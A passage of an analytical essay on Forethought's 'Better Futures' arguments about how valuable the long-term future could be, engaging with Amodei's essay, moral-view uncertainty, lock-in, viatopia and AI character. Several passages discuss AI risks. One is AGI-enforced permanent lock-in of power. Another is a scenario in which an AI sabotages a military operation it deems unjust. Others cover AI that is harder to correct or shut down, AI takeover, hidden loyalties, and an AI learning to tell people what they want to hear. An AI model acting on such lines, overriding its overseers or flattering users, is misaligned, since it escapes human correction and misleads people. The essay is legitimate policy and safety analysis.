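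One version of the model has five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a future's value is the product of all five. The mean score on each factor is 0.5, but the mean product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The best feasible future is defined as the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% of the best feasible one, and only about 1.5% of futures are mostly-great.

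That 6.5% is close to the Flourishing figures in MacAskill's examples, but it depends on the choice of five factors. With three factors the mean product would be 0.125, and with ten it would be 0.001. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critical reply, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best one. Carl Shulman objected that with so many factors, people would still get many of them wrong after fixing a few. MacAskill replied that this is true of 100 factors but perhaps not of five.

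The critical reply also objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse said he and MacAskill had set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely. Including them would lower the average further and make survival less valuable. If Flourishing became negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

Assuming the factors are independent makes a large difference. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about space too. If the five scores were always identical, the mean product would be one sixth, more than five times its value under independence, even though the mean score on each factor would still be 0.5. About 13% of futures would then be mostly-great. MacAskill notes the awkward implication that one decision-maker who might get everything right could be better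 in expectation than many who each get some things right. He says people should handle this argument with care, given the terrible record of centralised power.

Multiplying the scores matters even more. If value were the average of the five scores, the mean future would score 0.5 and the best feasible future, at the 99.9th percentile, would score about 0.87. The mean future would then be worth about 57% of the best feasible one, so it would be mostly-great.

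Multiplication is right for some of the factors. For example, total wellbeing is the number of people times their average wellbeing, so a low figure for either keeps the total low. Multiplication is less obviously right for inequality or a ban on some valuable good, which might only subtract a fixed amount from the value of an otherwise good world. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a world to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be closer to that of a median life than to the best lives, which is a serious loss but still leaves it well above zero.

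### Easygoing and fussy moral views

The second argument in "No Easy Eutopia" does not depend on the toy model. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view easygoing if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if few do. Specifically, a view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of likely futures are mostly-great by its standards, assuming humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome.

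On some views, including total utilitarianism, value is proportional to the resources people use well. People could eventually reach or affect about 20 billion galaxies. On these views, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and the common-sense utopia would achieve far less.

Forethought thinks a surviving civilisation would probably spread to other stars anyway, so size alone does not make these views fussy. If most ways of using a galaxy were at least half as good as the best way, a mostly-great future could come about without anyone aiming for it. The argument therefore also requires that the best uses of resources be much better than typical ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but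 this is weak evidence about what minds across billions of galaxies could experience.

Forethought's researchers mention evidence on the other side in *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 essay against treating existential risk as the only priority. The perceived strength of a stimulus tends to grow only with the logarithm of its physical strength, which suggests that extreme experiences are less exceptional. The researchers said they "wouldn't bet on" the best uses being orders of magnitude better than almost all others. "No Easy Eutopia" requires only a weaker claim, but the doubt applies to that claim too.

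The natural way to defend the common-sense utopia is to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the paper behind the January essay, grants that this is intuitive, since no future seems good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction when the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Whether a view with such a limit is easygoing depends on what the limit applies to.

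- **The value of the whole universe.** The universe is probably so large that humanity can add only a tiny amount to its value. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so in practice value still grows in step with resources.
- **Humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately.** Suppose the common-sense utopia, around a single star, gets more than halfway to the limit on good things, and the limit on bad things works the same way. A civilisation around 10²² stars that devoted just one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would have a whole star system's worth of them. That would cost it more than half of the possible value.
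- **Humanity's contribution, after subtracting the bad from the good.** Here a small share of bad things hardly matters once there is enough good, so the view is easygoing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find the last of these implausible. On that view, if good and bad things exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would lift the value of the whole future from 0 to mostly-great. In a comment on the summary, a reader, OscarD, proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy place would barely change the result. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and credited the idea to Yew-Kwang Ng. But he thought such a view would still tend to favour extinction, because it limits how good the future can be but not how bad.

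Fussy views have implications that are at least as hard to accept as those of easygoing views. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Philosophers have also proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. Strange implications are therefore a weak reason to reject only the easygoing views.

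Someone unsure which view is right might average a future's value across the views. In an example from Forethought, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views that have a limit. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, which is enough to make it mostly-great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject simple averaging because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every view. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under simple averaging, that discovery would have cut the weight of the view without a limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse think better methods give that view more influence, but those methods produce very different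 results. They compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging makes the riskier option far worse than extinction, while one of the alternatives makes it far better than the cautious option.

All these numbers also require a single scale for every future. The gamble test works only if, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave it for further work. Someone might think that a world of friendship, effort and art is neither better nor worse than a world of constant bliss, nor exactly as good. If so, a Flourishing of 10% and a ratio of 36 would have no definite meaning. Narrower comparisons would still make sense. A world where people mistreat digital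 minds is worse than an otherwise identical world where people treat them well, even if nobody can rank either against a world without digital minds.

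## Is deliberate work on flourishing needed now, and could it succeed?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they ask whether people will aim at the best futures and what happens if only some do. MacAskill once thought that a future in which humanity survives would, in expectation, achieve less than 1% of its potential. Hearing some of these arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and studying them more closely lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

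### Will people want the same good future?

Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls his vision radical but also "overdetermined", as if most attempts to imagine a good world ended up in roughly the same place. He starts from intuitions that few people reject. It is easy to argue that children should not die of preventable diseases, and then that everyone's children have an equal right to be saved. Most people also think that someone who hurts others needlessly should be punished, and it is a short step to punishing everyone by the same rules. He argues that these intuitions, along with the intuition that people should run their own lives, eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. He calls this at least a statistical tendency, and thinks AI could speed it up.

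Amodei takes his example from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. A man from the Culture, a society whose principles resemble Amodei's, visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through a game so complex that each player's strategy reflects their politics. He beats the emperor. But Banks decided who would win, so the story only illustrates the claim. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei hopes AI will favour democracy everywhere, but that depends on democracies controlling the most powerful systems first, so even on his own account, good arguments might not be enough.

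Forethought accepts that people with very different outlooks now value health, wealth and autonomy, but doubts that this agreement will last. Those goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them and people can redesign their minds, the theories of wellbeing that agree today would imply very different ways to live.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

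Amodei could point to the abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights as evidence for the tendency he describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the wronged groups drove much of this progress themselves, by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and companies could design digital minds never to complain. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend might stop once human labour has no economic value. This last point damages Amodei's argument most, because if it is right, powerful AI would remove the cause of the trend he expects it to speed up.

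Superintelligent advisers could settle some moral disputes by correcting factual mistakes and bad logic, but they might not settle the rest. If there is an objective moral truth, it could be so strange that people would refuse to act on it, or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't, people's conclusions will depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who agree that only total happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If the range of very good futures is as narrow as Forethought thinks, each might consider the other's ideal world nearly worthless.

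Wealth gives some reason for hope, because people who have satisfied their own wants may spend more on others. But billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rough calculation to argue against everyone seeking power for their own values, even if values diverge this much. Suppose values never converge, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if one particular person ruled everything. That person could raise this to a millionth by multiplying their power by 100. If values do converge, the future is worth far more, and the same person could add about as much value by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. The calculation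 depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's guess that a life's work can raise the chance of survival by at least that much.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei says the good world he describes will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle", and that not everyone will share its values. In January 2026 he called it "deeply unclear" whether existing institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. Forethought accepts that people could make the world far better by acting on the values they already share. The two sides disagree about what happens after people have made the improvements that nearly everyone wants.

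### Trade and threats

People who disagree can still trade, and Forethought considers this the most likely route to a mostly-great future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People could also create minds that are both blissful and wise, which would satisfy those who value either quality. A minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better.

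Trade helps much less when each group wants unlimited resources for its own very specific purpose, because a compromise would give each group little more than it would get from dividing the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources in this way as in the whole population. So if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still make up only about one in 100 of those people, and they might not agree with each other.

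Threats could destroy the value that trade makes possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Either his resources go to things he thinks worthless, or the animals suffer. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones, so threats that are carried out could cancel most of the future's value even if they use only a small share of resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

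How much trade achieves depends on which moral view is correct, and in particular on whether there is a limit to how good a future can be.

| Correct moral view | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats? | If society prevents such threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
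| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| No upper limit, similar weights | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely in most cases |
| No upper limit, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats therefore matters a great deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied the problem closely. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats. Trade further depends on power staying spread out, because if a few people control everything, those with the best values may have nothing to bargain with.

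### Can superintelligence settle these questions later?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development and other research, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for working only on alignment now and leaving everything else until later. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, it can answer the remaining questions better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for many problems. For example, there is less point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

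But some dangers arrive before superintelligence does. A small group could use less capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if that group controlled it. Some opportunities also disappear once people know who built superintelligence first. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds it first will share the benefits, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The winner would no longer have that reason to share. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.

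This reply matters for the long run only if early decisions have lasting effects. Sceptics think the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that past regimes lost control because rulers died, their successors had different values, and new technology or foreign rivals disrupted their plans. Advanced AI could remove all of these causes.

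MacAskill describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of the police and military robots. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places in case one was destroyed. It would occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

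Rulers might also live indefinitely or run as digital copies. They could design the next generation to share their values, so that nobody would want to rebel. Whoever settled other star systems first might keep them for good. Control could also become permanent in stages. A government that secures its power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

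He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a judgement, not the result of a model. Even if he is right, two thirds of the variance will remain, which leaves a lot for future people and their AI systems to decide. The case for acting now is strongest for preventing an early seizure of power, because waiting could remove the chance to act at all. It is weaker for questions such as what kind of experience is best, as long as nobody closes off the options first.

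### What Forethought wants people to do

MacAskill lists possible actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful. To prevent AI-enabled autocracy, he wants rules that make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, along with tests for hidden loyalties to particular leaders. He also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's systems control everything.

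He would also delay claims on space resources. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. A new space law could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance because few people expect such travel soon.

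Where nobody yet knows the right answer, MacAskill wants laws that expire unless governments renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries to join. He would also make laws on the rights of AI systems temporary. Otherwise, AI systems might remain property simply because their owners had grown used to owning them.

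Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for these decisions. Governments could require humans to stay involved in AI research, or agree to limit how many chips and power stations they build each year. The three company heads have since backed slowing down, mainly for safety. One of MacAskill's methods is to give a single country or coalition a clear enough lead that it can slow down without falling behind, but this could produce the concentration of power he fears. He acknowledged this tension in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. He prefers a coalition of democracies because one democracy might turn authoritarian, but five probably wouldn't all do so. That is close to Amodei's entente strategy, though Forethought has more reason to worry about making the coalition's advantage permanent.

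The values of AI systems are another concern. MacAskill would like AI to be unsure about morality and to want to find out what is good. An AI that reflects on morality in a slightly wrong way might correct the error, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. But an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may be harder for people to correct or shut down, so this aim can conflict with safety. MacAskill also doubts that companies will build such AI, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy.

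### AI character

By 2026 MacAskill was putting more emphasis on AI character, which companies can already change. In *AI character is a big deal*, he and Tom Davidson argue that an AI's stable dispositions, such as how honest or obedient it is, could affect many of the world's most important decisions. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it. AI systems may end up in similar positions. If a general asks an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him, its choice to help or refuse could decide whether a coup succeeds.

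The main counterargument is that companies have little freedom to choose their AI's character. Customers and armies will choose the AI that does what they want, and users can often get around an AI's refusals by rewording a task or splitting it up. MacAskill and Davidson think these pressures narrow the range of possible characters but still leave companies a choice. For example, constitutional crises are rare, so how an AI behaves in one has almost no effect on sales. The public also hasn't decided what to expect from AI, and early products may shape those expectations.

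However, governments care most about what AI does in rare crises. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, an AI sabotages a military operation it believes is unjust, and the president replaces it with a competitor's obedient model. They therefore suggest working out rules with the powerful parties in advance, which could produce an AI that is less idealistic but more likely to stay in use.

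Wiblin also raised the worry that people may find it creepy if an AI tries to improve them according to its maker's values. MacAskill answered that AI should have broad prosocial drives and help people reflect, without promoting a particular moral view. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that good moral reasoning is hard to train because people disagree about what it looks like, and that an AI might just learn to tell people what they want to hear.

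### Viatopia

People need some common aim to choose between these proposals. MacAskill suggests viatopia, a stage from which society would have a good chance of reaching a near-best future, whatever form that takes. His January 2026 note for Forethought sets a more exact test, requiring a viatopia's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. In his illustration with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, the expected value was 8%, so reaching viatopia from there would multiply it by more than six.

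The idea differs from utopianism because people don't have to know what the final society should look like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. It also differs from solving problems one at a time, because it gives people a way to decide which problems matter most. He suggests several conditions:

- material abundance, advanced science and a very low risk of catastrophe
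- the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade
- a wide range of futures still open
- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values
- debates that better arguments tend to win, and fair ways of making decisions
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

Nobody could directly measure whether a society had reached the 50% mark, so people would have to rely on these conditions. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and Amodei would probably accept most of it. Their biggest difference is that MacAskill treats abundance and safety as a position from which to choose a future, so a society that reached them would still have to make that choice.

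The last condition raises a problem, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are themselves a kind of lock-in. MacAskill told Wiblin that the US Constitutional Convention is a useful model because it fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. But the choice of process can greatly affect the outcome. Forethought points out that majority voting lets most people ban something a minority values highly, while bargaining might protect it. Expiry dates would help, but somebody would still have to set and enforce them.

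It is also unclear who would decide that people had reflected enough. A reader of the Forethought note suggested that society should never give a final answer and always stay open to change. Nobody would then have to declare reflection finished, but someone would still have to stop groups from settling distant galaxies or fixing their descendants' beliefs while reflection continued. MacAskill adds that reflection may not take long, because AI could do so much of it. If so, people who distrust AI would have little time to check its conclusions before others acted on them.

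Another reader objected to the word "we", arguing that if people could agree on where to go, they would have done so already. Viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia, because people who want different futures may still want to keep those futures possible. But the most powerful people would have to accept limits on what they can do, and they may have the least reason to.

### Tractability and survival

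Even if the problem is as large as Forethought thinks, it may be too hard to influence. In Forethought's list of actions, MacAskill accepts that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling those actions are. One of his own examples is discouraging. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods better than letting whoever gets the most votes win, yet hardly any major institution uses them, because changing how people vote changes who has power. Reforming how superintelligence is controlled would threaten much larger interests.

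Space governance is a similar case. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader argued that countries rarely agree on space treaties and that a dominant power could ignore them anyway. Moorhouse agreed that binding treaties shouldn't be the main hope, and he didn't think space governance should be the next big cause. He defended research on it because expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries, and because some policies don't need a treaty. These reasons justify a small research programme, but they don't show that it can change how the galaxies are allocated.

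Another reader in the thread compared society to a ship and preferred improving it to steering it towards a distant island. Forethought itself doubts that people will reach the island, so the reader thought reliable improvements might be a better aim. But most of Forethought's proposals, such as better decision-making and more widely shared power, are improvements to the ship. The disagreement matters when an improvement closes off better options, as a treaty would if it brought peace by permanently dividing up space.

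Those who put survival first have a stronger objection. A commenter on *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* argued that the paper assumes people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has established. If they can't, plans for AI rights and space will achieve nothing. But some work on flourishing also helps with survival. An AI that refuses to join coups makes it harder for a small group to seize power, and MacAskill and Davidson think some character traits would also make AI less likely to take over. In other cases the two goals conflict. Building superintelligence in a single project might be safer, but MacAskill thinks it looks worse once people consider who would control the result.

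MacAskill also argues in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that preventing extinction may do less for the long run than people assume. If humans died out, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation and, if none did, about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less for the long run, but only if those other civilisations were as good as humanity's. Nobody has much evidence on that, and extinction would still harm people alive today just as much. Moorhouse makes a more ordinary case in the thread, that most of Forethought's subjects could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

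Participants in the thread also disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted to pause immediately, so that people could work out how to make AI a good moral adviser before it became more powerful. Another, who called their view very tentative, preferred an international pause in two years, when AI could help with the work and the pause might be ten times as useful. This participant conceded that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely. Waiting also works only if people can still stop in two years, and Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over the internet is a reason to doubt that they can.
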